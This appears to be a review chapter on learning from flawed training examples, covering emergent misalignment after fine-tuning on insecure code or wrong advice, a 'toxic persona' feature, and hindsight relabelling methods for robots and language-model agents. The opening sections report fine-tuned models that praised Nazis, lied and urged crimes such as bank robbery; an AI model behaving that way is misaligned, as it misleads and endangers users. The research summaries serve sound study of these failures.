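Wrong examples can also change how a model behaves on subjects the examples never mention. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with code that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the assistant's answers didn't mention the holes. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) revisit this experiment in *Conditional misalignment*.

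Besides writing bad code, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The test questions included innocent ones such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Betley and colleagues named the effect *emergent misalignment*. They count an answer as misaligned, roughly, if it shows harmful intentions or encourages harm.

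Most of the model's answers were still normal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the headline rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because those questions had produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues also made two altered versions of the training set. One kept the requests but replaced the insecure code with secure code. Models trained on it behaved normally, so fine-tuning on code wasn't in itself the cause. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on this version didn't become broadly misaligned either.

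This second control is some of the best evidence that relabelling can work. The responses were identical, so only the requests can explain the difference in what the models learned. Betley and colleagues suggest that the request changes what the code implies about the assistant. A login page with a hidden vulnerability implies an incompetent or malicious programmer if the user asked for an ordinary login page, but a helpful one if a teacher asked for a vulnerable example.

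However, models trained on the classroom version still write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original, according to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). Some of the broader misalignment also returns if the prompt mentions teaching a class on cybersecurity. The control therefore shows that changing the request can keep a bad lesson from spreading to ordinary conversations without removing it.

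### Why a narrow flaw spreads

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause of emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

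Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks this activity down into many separate patterns. One pattern that became much stronger is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. When they strengthened this "toxic persona" pattern in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less frequent.

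Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write in the voices of many characters, including villains and jokers. A villain's voice makes bad car advice more probable, so strengthening it lowers the loss on the training examples. But it also makes harmful answers on other subjects more probable. This account would also explain the classroom control, because a model doesn't need a villain's voice to predict that a helpful assistant will do what a teacher asks.

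Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. Misalignment appeared by the time 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it took 75% bad examples. Ouyang and colleagues found harmful answers to unrelated questions only after at least 75% of the finance answers were wrong. But they always took the model's most likely words, so they would have missed behaviour the model shows only occasionally. The internal pattern was a more sensitive sign than either test, growing noticeably stronger with only 5% bad examples.

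The damage was easy to reverse, at least on the main test. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers of a model trained on insecure code, and training on a similar number of correct health answers reduced them to 0.5%.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment is also less universal than it first seemed. They repeated the experiment and reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models they tested, only the two largest instruction-tuned ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs. Misalignment also came late in training. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, a developer could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

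Insecure code may just be a weak trigger of misalignment in small models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time after training on other data. Misalignment rates are also hard to compare across studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that they depend on the judge model and its cut-off, and that a model made less capable by fine-tuning can be hard to tell from a misaligned one.

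Nearly all of this bad data came from models that researchers had told to give wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, and it became mildly misaligned as it became slightly incoherent. They didn't test bad advice that people had given in good faith. Sincere mistakes might not strengthen a villainous persona, since the person making them is trying to help.

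### Misconceptions that people share

Language models can learn common misconceptions from ordinary internet text, such as the belief that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, even if nobody plants them in the training data. In 2021, Lin and colleagues tested several families of models on 817 questions about such misconceptions. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. They concluded that training on objectives other than imitation would improve truthfulness more than making models bigger.

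Models have improved a lot since then. In 2025, Lin and colleagues released a revised version of TruthfulQA in which the model chooses between a true and a false answer. Current models score close to humans on it, according to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026).

But a model can get many of these questions right from the wording of the answers alone. Namjoo and colleagues built a simple classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and the number of negations, and not the question. It told true answers from false ones 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was the most useful clue, because the truthful answer to a question about a myth is often some form of "no". They also cite a small language model that was trained to choose answers without the questions and reached 83%.

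Today's models have probably stopped repeating many famous misconceptions, but a high score on the test doesn't show how much of this comes from knowledge and how much from a habit of denying folklore. Namjoo and colleagues cut the test from 790 pairs of answers to 476 to remove most of the surface clues. Even a perfect score on the shorter version would be weak evidence of how models handle misconceptions too obscure to be in it.

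Fine-tuning can also undo the improvement. Dubiński and colleagues report that Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models scored only 47.4% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, even though the training examples had nothing to do with folklore. The models probably still had the knowledge but became less likely to use it, since 6,000 pieces of code seem unlikely to have taught them new superstitions.

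People also share habits of reasoning that cause errors, known as *cognitive biases*. In the framing effect, for example, people view an operation more favourably when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate. Language models show many of the same biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes a study that tested a range of models for eight biases and found behaviour consistent with the bias in 18% to 57% of cases.

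Language models' biases seem to come mostly from pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports an experiment that swapped fine-tuning sets between pretrained models. Models built from the same pretrained model had similar biases, and the choice of fine-tuning set made only a small difference.

Fine-tuning can reduce a model's biases or add new ones. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* cites one study in which biases of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another in which instruction tuning introduced biases that the pretrained model lacked. Still, if most of a bias is present before fine-tuning, relabelling the fine-tuning examples probably won't remove it.

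### When bad pretraining data helps

Cleaning the pretraining text can make a model harder to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%.

Models trained on more 4chan text generally wrote more toxic text at first. An automatic scorer rated toxicity from 0 to 100, and the clean model averaged 41, while the model trained with 10% 4chan text averaged 50. The order reversed after Li and colleagues tried to make the models politer.

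| Treatment | Toxicity with clean pretraining | Toxicity with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

*Steering* shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. *Preference training*, here DPO, teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. The 4chan text helped most with steering and hardly at all with ordinary fine-tuning.

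Li and colleagues attribute this to how a network stores concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has independent directions, so rare concepts have to share directions. If toxicity shares a direction with something useful, a developer can't remove one without damaging the other. Li and colleagues trained a toy network on artificial sequences and found that a rare pattern overlapped less with the others as they added more examples of it. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers also detected toxicity slightly better from the internal activity of the model whose training data included 4chan than from that of the model trained without it.

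Steered models became more toxic again once the share of 4chan text passed 10%, although they remained less toxic than the clean model. The strong steering that produced the score of 2.6 also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering had almost no such effect.

This doesn't contradict the results on insecure code. The 4chan posts were part of pretraining and looked like forum posts, while the insecure code came from the assistant in reply to a user. Toxic language is also easy to recognise, which gives a developer a direction to steer away from. A sentence about knuckles and arthritis looks much the same whether it's true or false. Li and colleagues didn't test whether adding more misconceptions would make them easier to remove.

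## How hindsight relabelling turns a failed attempt into an example

If a Countdown player reaches 37 when the target is 40, the calculation is still a correct solution for a target of 37. In *hindsight relabelling*, a developer replaces a trajectory's intended goal with a goal the trajectory achieved, then trains a model on the new pair. Developers now apply the idea to language models, but Ghosh and colleagues credit the original observation to a 1993 paper by Leslie Kaelbling.

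### The algorithm

Hindsight relabelling has four steps.

1. Give a person or a policy a goal, and record the situations and actions that follow.
2. Find a goal that the trajectory achieved.
3. Put that goal in place of the intended one.
4. Train the policy on the recorded actions, with the new goal as part of its input.

If the learner makes the attempts itself, the developer goes back to step 1 with the improved policy and repeats the cycle.

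Step 2 is the job of the *relabeller*, a program or model that decides which goals a trajectory achieved. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, define what it has to do. Every goal g comes with a test f(s, g), which equals 1 if state s satisfies the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The relabeller is a function m that takes a state and returns a goal, and it must satisfy

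f(s, m(s)) = 1 for every state s

The state has to pass the test for whatever goal the relabeller picks. This is easy in a robot simulation where a goal is a position for a box, because m only has to return the box's position. It is harder for a conversation or a web search, where there is no simple test for what the agent achieved.

The swap makes sense because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions cause. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of someone learning hockey who shoots and misses the net on the right. A standard learning algorithm would learn only that the shot failed. But the puck would have travelled the same way wherever the net was, so the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

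### Learning from a reward

Andrychowicz and colleagues used relabelling in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Reinforcement learning works badly if the model almost never succeeds. Suppose a model can flip one of 40 switches at each step, and loses a point at every step until the switches match a random target pattern. There are about a trillion patterns, so nearly every attempt fails with the same score, and the model can't tell its better attempts from its worse ones.

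Every attempt still ends in some pattern of switches. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (HER) stores each step of an attempt with its original goal and reward, then stores it again with a goal the attempt did reach and a reward recalculated for that goal, so about half of the stored attempts contain a success. In this switch-flipping task, a standard algorithm could handle up to 13 switches without HER and up to 50 with it.

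In the main experiments, a simulated robot arm had to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The standard algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with HER and none without it. Andrychowicz and colleagues then ran the lifting policy on a real robot. It succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it to tolerate small errors in the box's measured position.

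Relabelling each step with four or eight new goals, taken from states the same attempt reached later, gave the best results. Goals drawn at random from all of training gave the worst. Using more than eight new goals per step lowered performance, because too little of the data kept its original goals.

A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), liked the idea but worried that it would rarely apply without a great deal of insight into the task. For example, a robot learning to kick a ball into a goal would first need help to reach and touch the ball. If it never touches the ball, it only produces examples of leaving the ball where it was, and no number of those will teach it to kick.

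Andrychowicz and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. At first they could train the lifting task only by starting half of the attempts with the box already in the robot's grip. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table, where a robot that can't yet lift the box can push it to the target.

### Imitating the relabelled attempt

Ghosh and colleagues' method, *goal-conditioned supervised learning*, needs no reward. It treats the relabelled attempt as an expert demonstration and imitates it. For any two moments in a trajectory, h steps apart, the method creates a training example with the loss

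loss = −log p(aₜ | sₜ, goal = sₜ₊ₕ, h)

where sₜ is the state at the earlier moment, aₜ is the action the agent took there, and sₜ₊ₕ is the state it had reached h steps later. A trajectory of 50 steps gives 1,225 such pairs. The agent collects new trajectories, adds them to the old ones, trains on everything and repeats.

Hindsight relabelling treats even a beginner's failed attempts as expert behaviour, which is reasonable only because Ghosh and colleagues judge an attempt by where it ends, not by the route taken. They call this standard *last-timestep optimality*. Suppose a visitor sets out for the railway station, wanders for an hour and ends up at the museum. By this standard, the walk is a perfect demonstration of how to be at the museum after an hour. It would be a poor example if success meant getting there quickly.

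Imitation learning treats a relabelled attempt as something to copy, including any detours. In HER, the agent loses a point for every step it spends away from the goal, so a long route scores worse than a short one even after relabelling. HER uses the relabelled attempt to learn where certain actions lead, and can still prefer a faster route if it finds one.

False labels are also more harmful in imitation than in HER. If HER stores a step with a goal that the attempt never reached, the recalculated reward records a failure. An imitator is trained without rewards, so it learns to take those actions whenever someone asks for that goal.

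Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the policy that best imitates the relabelled data also has the best possible chance of reaching its goals. The same action in the same state must always have the same result, and the policy that collects the data must have some chance of taking every possible action. If a policy's action probabilities differ from the ideal ones by at most ε, its success rate falls short of the best by less than ε times the number of steps. In a 50-step task, an error of one percentage point per step therefore guarantees only that the success rate is within 50 percentage points of the best.

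The method did better in practice than this suggests. Ghosh and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and turning an object with a robotic claw. It matched or beat a reinforcement-learning method that used HER, and did slightly worse than another method only at opening a door. It also learned fairly direct routes, although its definition of success doesn't favour them. Ghosh and colleagues suspect this is because one network has to handle both short and long time limits, which pushes it towards behaviour that works for either.

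The method learned much more slowly when Ghosh and colleagues collected all the data with one fixed policy. Relabelling human mistakes may run into the same problem, because a set of human demonstrations is usually fixed too. People also don't try every possible action, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to their demonstrations even in a perfectly predictable world.

### Four premises

The case for hindsight relabelling rests on four premises.

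1. The new label is true.
2. The actions that reached the new goal are good actions for reaching it.
3. Training on those actions makes the model better at reaching that goal.
4. This skill carries over to the goals people want.

The label "put a mug on a fridge" is true, and the simulator can confirm it by checking where the mug ended up. Most of the agent's actions served that goal, but the visit to the microwave didn't. Training on the trajectory would probably make the agent better at putting mugs on fridges. Whether it would also help the agent put a cool cup in a cabinet depends on how much the two tasks share. Both involve finding an object, picking it up and carrying it to the fridge, but the trajectory contains no example of cooling something or using a cabinet.

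Experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues support the last two premises in simple physical tasks. Practising with targets they had reached by accident clearly helped robots reach the targets that the experimenters chose, even when a robot only ever had to reach one target. The researchers suggest that the achieved goals act as a natural curriculum, easy at first and harder as the agent improves.

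But these tasks suit relabelling unusually well. The goals and the robot's accidental results were all positions, and pushing a box ten centimetres to the left is good practice for pushing it twelve. Requests to a language model are not related in such a simple way. A failed attempt to book a flight might achieve "open the airline's website and search for the wrong date", which few people would ask for. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how accurate the labels are and how well the skills transfer in language-model agents. The second premise can also fail when the agent was lucky or took an unnecessary risk.

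### Relabelling what people do

HER and goal-conditioned supervised learning used the learner's own trajectories, but the same methods can use other people's demonstrations. In *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, Ding and colleagues (2019) relabelled demonstrations by experts who had reached their goals. An expert who walks from the hotel to the station by way of the market has also shown how to get from the hotel to the market, and from the market to the station. Relabelling each step with places the expert reached later turns one walk into many examples. Ding and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with only 20 demonstrations each, and consider it most useful when demonstrations are scarce.

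They assume that the experts took approximately the fastest route. This makes every part of the demonstration a good example, because any section of a fastest route is also the fastest way between its two ends. If a quicker way from the hotel to the market existed, the expert could have used it to reach the station sooner.

Flawed demonstrators break this assumption in only some parts of a demonstration. Suppose a visitor walks straight from the hotel to the market, circles it for half an hour and then walks straight to the station. The walks to the market and from the market to the station are still good examples. Only examples that include some of the circling are bad, so a developer who relabels short stretches could use much of a roundabout demonstration. Ding and colleagues also reduce the weight of imitation during training and rely more on a reward for reaching the goal, which allows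 the agent to become better than its experts.

People can also give demonstrations without an assigned goal. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, used recordings of people who steered a simulated robot arm around a table and played with objects such as a door, a drawer, a block and some buttons. They cut the recordings into windows of one to two seconds and used the last image of each window as its goal.

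Pictures are an awkward way to give a robot orders, so Lynch and Sermanet also wanted it to follow written instructions. They showed untrained annotators a small sample of windows and asked what instruction would get the robot from the first image to the last, such as "open the door". These hindsight instructions covered less than 1% of the data. They then trained one policy on both kinds of goal, using separate networks to convert images and sentences into a shared internal form. The robot learned most of its movements from the picture goals, and the few sentences were enough to connect those movements to language.

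In the version published in 2021, Lynch and Sermanet compared this approach with ordinary demonstrations of tasks chosen in advance. They tested written instructions for 18 kinds of task, with the robot working from camera images. A policy trained on the ordinary demonstrations succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 47% for one trained on a restricted amount of play and 69% for one trained on all of it. On chains of four instructions, the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 52% for the one trained on all of the play.

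This is good evidence that people can supply useful labels after the fact. It is weaker evidence about failures, because the people at play had no assigned goal to fail at. They were also mostly doing sensible things with the objects, so relabelling had little to repair.

Labels written by people are expensive, but a model can supply them instead. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, started with 80,000 demonstrations of people steering a real robot around an office kitchen. They paid annotators to describe 2,800 of these and used the descriptions to fine-tune CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP then chose the best matches for the remaining demonstrations from about 18,700 candidate instructions.

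One demonstration can have several correct labels. If the leftmost of three cans holds cola and a robot lifts it, the robot has picked up a can of cola, picked up the left can and taken a first step towards clearing the table. Training with the extra labels improved performance on 60 new instructions by over 41%. Most labels are relevant when each demonstration gets only one, but Xiao and colleagues warn that asking for more, such as the ten per demonstration that give 800,000 examples, also brings in more false ones. The researchers could also keep only the labels that CLIP scored above a confidence threshold, which left 17,000 examples at the strictest of three settings.

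### Labels for human gameplay

Video games are another large source of human behaviour that developers can label afterwards. For *GameHorizon Suite*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) recorded 5,000 hours of play by 100 experienced players in 21 games, including every key press and mouse movement. A model that processes both images and text then wrote instructions at three time scales. The shortest cover actions of one to five seconds, such as reloading a weapon, the next cover a minute or two, and the longest cover strategies of five to eight minutes. Because the model followed fine detail poorly over long recordings, it labelled the short clips first and then merged neighbouring clips that seemed to serve the same purpose. This produced about 6.2 million instructions.

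Wang and colleagues used the data mainly to test existing models. The models were 7.2 percentage points better at choosing a player's future actions when given the medium and long instructions with the images than when given the images alone, so the labels carry information about what players will do next.

However, these labels differ from strict hindsight labels, because a model that merges clips by their apparent purpose labels them with what the player was trying to do, which may not be what the player achieved. "Defend the bridge" is a fair description of five minutes of fighting even if the player loses the bridge at the end. A model trained on that pair would learn to respond to a request to defend a bridge with play that loses it. This would matter a lot for recordings of beginners, but probably little for recordings of experienced players who mostly succeed.

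*SIMA 2*, a 2025 report by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team on an agent that plays many 3D games, describes a similar source of data. Humans produced most of the gameplay the agent learned from, and for part of it they described their own actions afterwards. Players know what they meant to do, which helps them name the purpose of an action but also makes it easy to write down the goal they intended instead of the one they achieved.

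### The first version for language models

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues introduced *Hindsight Instruction Relabeling*, which treats the instruction to a language model as its goal. As far as they knew, this was the first use of hindsight relabelling on language models. The method alternates between two phases. In the first, the model answers questions at a temperature of 1 so that its answers vary. In the second, a program checks each answer, corrects the instruction to fit it, and fine-tunes the model on the result.

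They imagined quite detailed instructions, such as a request for an answer that ranks about 75% in the training data, but the ones they used were much simpler. Every question came with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". If the model's answer was wrong, the program changed the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem".

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on FLAN-T5-large, a small Google model, with 12 reasoning tasks from the BigBench collection. One task is to work out who ends up with which coloured ball after several people swap them. The averages over the 12 tasks were as follows.

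| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 27% |
| PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning | 35% |
| Imitating only the model's own right answers | 56% |
| Fine-tuning on the correct answers | 64% |
| Hindsight Instruction Relabeling | 68% |

The comparison with imitating only right answers is the most informative because, according to Zhang and colleagues, the two methods differed only in whether they used the failures. About three quarters of the gain came from three tasks. In one, with five people swapping balls, relabelling reached 61%, while imitating only right answers stayed at 16%.

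These scores may also be unstable. A smaller version of the model scored 68% with seven people and only 37% with five, although seven should be harder. The larger version scored 43% with seven and 61% with five. The size of the average gain is therefore uncertain, and results from a 2022 model that began at 27% may not apply to current models.

It's not obvious why training on wrong answers should help a model produce right ones. One possibility is that the model has to tell right answers from wrong ones to predict which answers follow which instruction. Ten of the 12 tasks were also multiple choice, where knowing that one answer is wrong narrows the options, for example from three to two. Zhang and colleagues also added a loss term that makes each answer less likely under the other prompts in the same batch, so the method wasn't relabelling alone.

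"Generate a wrong answer" is also a strange achieved goal because, unlike "Put a mug on a fridge", it describes only what the agent didn't do. In this respect the method resembles the "good" and "bad" markers that Korbak and colleagues added to pretraining text.

### When changing the target can save a wrong answer

A model is asked to make 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 5, using each number once. It answers 3 × 5 + 2 × 4, which makes 23. (One correct answer is 2 × (3 + 4 + 5).) Changing the request to "make 23" turns the failed attempt into a correct example. Any answer that follows the rules makes some number, so a calculator can do the relabelling.

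Even here the relabeller has to check more than the result. If the model had answered 4 × 5 + 3, it would have left out the 2, so the relabeller would also need to remove the 2 from the request. If it had written "3 × 5 = 15, 2 × 4 = 9, and 15 + 9 = 24", changing the target wouldn't fix the example, because 2 × 4 isn't 9.

In the second sum, someone asks for 17 × 24 and the model answers 398 instead of 408. The question fixes the answer, so there is no target to change. A relabeller that must produce true labels has two options.

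A relabeller can turn a wrong answer into a correct example by changing the question. If a model asked for 17 × 24 wrote only "398", that would be a correct answer to 2 × 199. But a calculator could produce an equally good example from scratch, and this one contains nothing about 17 × 24. If the model showed its working, some of it may be worth keeping. Suppose it wrote that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, and 340 + 58 = 398. The first and last steps are correct answers to smaller questions, so a relabeller could save them as separate examples. The middle step, which caused the failure, is still wrong, since 17 × 4 is 68.

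The other option is to keep the question and ask for a wrong answer, as Zhang and colleagues did. This directly trains the model to get 17 × 24 wrong on request. The new label is true, but it gives the model almost no information about the right answer, because it would be equally true of 397, 12 or a million. A wrong choice among three options would rule out one of the three.

So a new target can save an attempt that was meant to achieve a result, such as putting a mug in a certain place or making a number from other numbers, but not one that was meant to match a fact it can't change. Misconceptions, like the second sum, fail to match a fact. Changing the target doesn't make it true that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, although that sentence would be a good answer to someone who asked for a common myth about joints.

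## Results of hindsight relabelling in language-model agents

Relabelling a language-model agent's attempt means working out, from a long record of actions and replies, what the agent achieved. In *Spinning Straw into Gold*, Li and colleagues use a second language model to do this, which produced the new label in the example of the mug on the fridge. They call their method *Hindsight Supervised Learning*, and they test whether its labels are correct and whether training on them helps the agent do the tasks people set.

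### Finding every goal in a run

The agent is Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with a billion parameters, and the relabeller is a related model with 70 billion. Li and colleagues first fine-tune the agent on expert demonstrations, then repeat a cycle of four steps.

1. The agent attempts 18 tasks from the training set.
2. The relabeller reads each run and lists every goal the agent achieved, whether or not anyone asked for it. In ALFWorld it chooses from six kinds of goal, such as putting an object somewhere, heating it first, or examining it under a lamp. If the agent achieved none of them, Li and colleagues discard the run.
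3. For each achieved goal, they keep the run up to the moment of success, and the relabeller marks every action as relevant or irrelevant to that goal.
4. The agent trains on expert demonstrations and relabelled examples together, with a weight of 0.7 on the former and 0.3 on the latter. Only the 100 newest relabelled examples stay in use.

The relabeller works without a reward or a list of correct actions. It also takes successful runs as input, because a run in which an agent puts two mugs on a shelf also shows how to put one there.

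The loss on a relabelled example is

loss = −(1/T) Σₜ zₜ log p(aₜ | history, new goal)

where T is the number of actions, and zₜ is 1 if action aₜ is relevant and 0 if it isn't. An irrelevant action stays in the history, so the agent sees what happened, but training doesn't make that action more likely. This is *action masking*. In the mug example, a good relabeller would mask the visit to the microwave.

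Li and colleagues also sample some relabelled examples more often than others. If n of the T actions are relevant, the example gets a weight of

w = (n/T)^0.8 × n

A run with ten relevant actions out of ten has a weight of 10. With ten out of twenty the weight is 5.7, and with two out of two it is 2. The formula therefore gives more weight to long tasks, which tend to be harder, and to runs with few irrelevant actions.

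### What the error bound depends on

Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the agent's behaviour can differ from an expert's. The limit falls as the agent fits both kinds of training data better, and it also depends on two properties of the relabelled data.

One property is coverage of the expert's situations. For example, experts who clean things often stand at a sink holding a dirty cloth. If the relabelled runs rarely include that situation, the agent gets little practice at it. The limit depends on the situation the runs cover least, and the sampling weights are meant to improve coverage. The other property is the quality of the relabelled behaviour, meaning how closely it matches what an expert would do in the same situations. The mask is meant to improve this quality.

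The bound is too loose to guarantee much. It multiplies any shortfall in quality by 2(T − 1), which is 78 for ALFWorld's 40-step limit. The gap between agent and expert can't exceed 1 on the scale used, so the bound is informative only if the relabelled behaviour differs from the expert's by less than about 1.3%. The proof also assumes that the relabelled data include every situation an expert could reach.

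### Results on three benchmarks

Besides ALFWorld, Li and colleagues used PlanCraft, in which the agent crafts a requested item from the game Minecraft, and WebShop, in which it buys a product from a simulated online shop. WebShop scores each purchase by how well it fits the request, while ALFWorld and PlanCraft count successes. The preference training in the table favours expert demonstrations and penalises the agent's own failures. The ALFWorld and WebShop results are averages over three training runs, and the PlanCraft results come from one.

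| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | PlanCraft | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations | 79.5% | 75.9% | 70.0% | 62.6 |
| The same, with relabelling | 93.6% | 96.3% | 75.1% | 66.5 |
| Preference training | 84.5% | 81.1% | 71.3% | 69.3 |
| The same, with relabelling | 92.9% | 95.3% | 75.4% | 70.3 |

Relabelling helped most in ALFWorld, where an agent wandering round a house for 40 steps may achieve several goals by accident. A WebShop run lasts at most ten steps and ends when the agent buys something, so it can achieve only one goal. PlanCraft falls in between, because an agent can craft several items in one attempt. Penalising failures worked better than relabelling them on WebShop but worse in ALFWorld.

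Using a large model doesn't by itself explain the gains. When Li and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter model do the ALFWorld tasks itself, it completed 34% in familiar rooms and 21% in new ones. Adding the model's own demonstrations to the expert ones barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning. The model was much better at recognising what an agent had done, which supports their assumption that relabelling a task is easier than doing it.

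### Which parts of the method mattered

Li and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained the agent on ALFWorld using 800, 1,600, or the full set of more than 3,200 expert demonstrations. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest sets.

| Version | 800 demonstrations, familiar rooms | 800 demonstrations, new rooms | All demonstrations, familiar rooms | All demonstrations, new rooms |
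|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relabelling | 62.9% | 55.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% |
| Full method | 85.0% | 83.6% | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| Without the mask | 62.9% | 58.2% | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Without the sampling weights | 82.1% | 80.0% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| Relabelling only failed runs, by their final goal | 79.3% | 67.9% | 75.7% | 70.2% |

With 800 demonstrations, the full method did better than ordinary fine-tuning on four times as many. Li and colleagues report an improvement in new rooms from 55.2% to 83.6%, an increase of about half, though they describe it as nearly a doubling.

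Dropping the mask removed nearly all of this gain. Li and colleagues think this is because an agent trained on few demonstrations often goes back and forth, such as by visiting the same cupboard repeatedly, and imitation mixes these aimless moves with the purposeful ones. But with 1,600 demonstrations, the version without the mask beat ordinary fine-tuning by 15 points in familiar rooms and 18 in new ones, a very sudden change from the result with 800. The scores in the table seem to come from single training runs, and ordinary fine-tuning varied by three or four points between runs, so the result with 800 may partly be bad luck.

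Relabelling only the failures, with the last goal the agent achieved, is closest to the older robotics methods. With the full set of demonstrations, this method did worse than no relabelling. Li and colleagues point out that a better agent produces fewer failures to relabel, which would explain a smaller gain but not a loss. One possible reason for the loss is that relabelled examples make up 30% of the training however few there are, so the agent may have trained repeatedly on a small number of unusual runs.

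Much of the benefit therefore came from goals the agent achieved along the way, including in successful runs, so the method is less purely a repair for failures than the term "hindsight relabelling" suggests.

### Wrong labels and easy goals

Li and colleagues checked 200 relabelled examples by hand and found that 180 were correct. In one of the wrong ones, the run ended after the agent took a tomato to the fridge and cooled it. The relabeller gave this run the goal "put a cool tomato in fridge", although the agent never put the tomato down. An agent that imitates this example learns to stop one step too early.

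This accuracy of 90% also depends on a fixed list of goals. The relabeller chooses from six templates, which it wouldn't have outside a benchmark. Li and colleagues suggest collecting a list from users' requests, and they warn that some accidental goals may be useless to users or even malicious. In ALFWorld, all goals count as equally valuable and safe, so the benchmark can't test a safeguard against useless or malicious ones.

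Even a relabeller that is always right can produce an unbalanced training set, because agents achieve easy goals by accident more often than hard ones. In the expert demonstrations, tasks that involved putting one object somewhere were about as common as tasks that involved putting two there. In the relabelled data, the one-object tasks were twice as common. Examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the relabelled examples, because an agent rarely picks something up and then happens to switch on a lamp.

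The agent's skills followed the same pattern. After training with 800 expert demonstrations, it completed every task that involved putting one object somewhere, but only 55% of the lamp tasks. The sampling weights reduce this problem but can't solve it, because reweighting the data doesn't add the missing examples.

### Relabelling failures on the web

Ding's AgentHER is a four-stage pipeline that starts from a fixed collection of failed attempts and lets the relabeller write any request that fits what the agent did. The failures come from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model chosen because it fails in many different ways. Its tasks came from WebArena, a set of working websites including a shop and a forum, and from ToolBench, in which an agent calls online services.

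1. A program or model classifies each failure and discards runs with serious flaws, such as invented observations, or with nothing worth saving.
2. A program or model lists what the agent achieved, using only facts in the record.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a new request that the run would satisfy and rates its own confidence. A model from another company, Qwen2.5-72B, then checks the request against the run. If either is unconvinced, GPT-4o-mini can try again, up to three times in all.
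4. A program turns the accepted pairs into training examples.

The agent's actions stay unchanged and unmasked. A fallback rule can also accept a request that only GPT-4o-mini has rated, so the two judges don't always have to agree.

Ding relabelled 3,000 failed WebArena runs for about $3 and kept 71.5% of them. Three doctoral students rated a sample of the accepted pairs and found 97.1% valid on WebArena and 96.0% on ToolBench. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, the figures were 94.1% and 92.3%. The students also considered more than a third of the rejected pairs valid, so the filter wastes usable data.

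One of Ding's examples suggests that even two judges can miss a problem. A user asked for a list of a software project's open issues that nobody had updated in 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered for the recently updated ones, got eight, and reported that none was out of date. The other three were presumably the ones the user wanted. The relabelled request was to list all of the user's open issues with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted it with high confidence because the first search had returned all 11. But in the record Ding prints, the agent's final answer still mentions eight issues and lists none of them.

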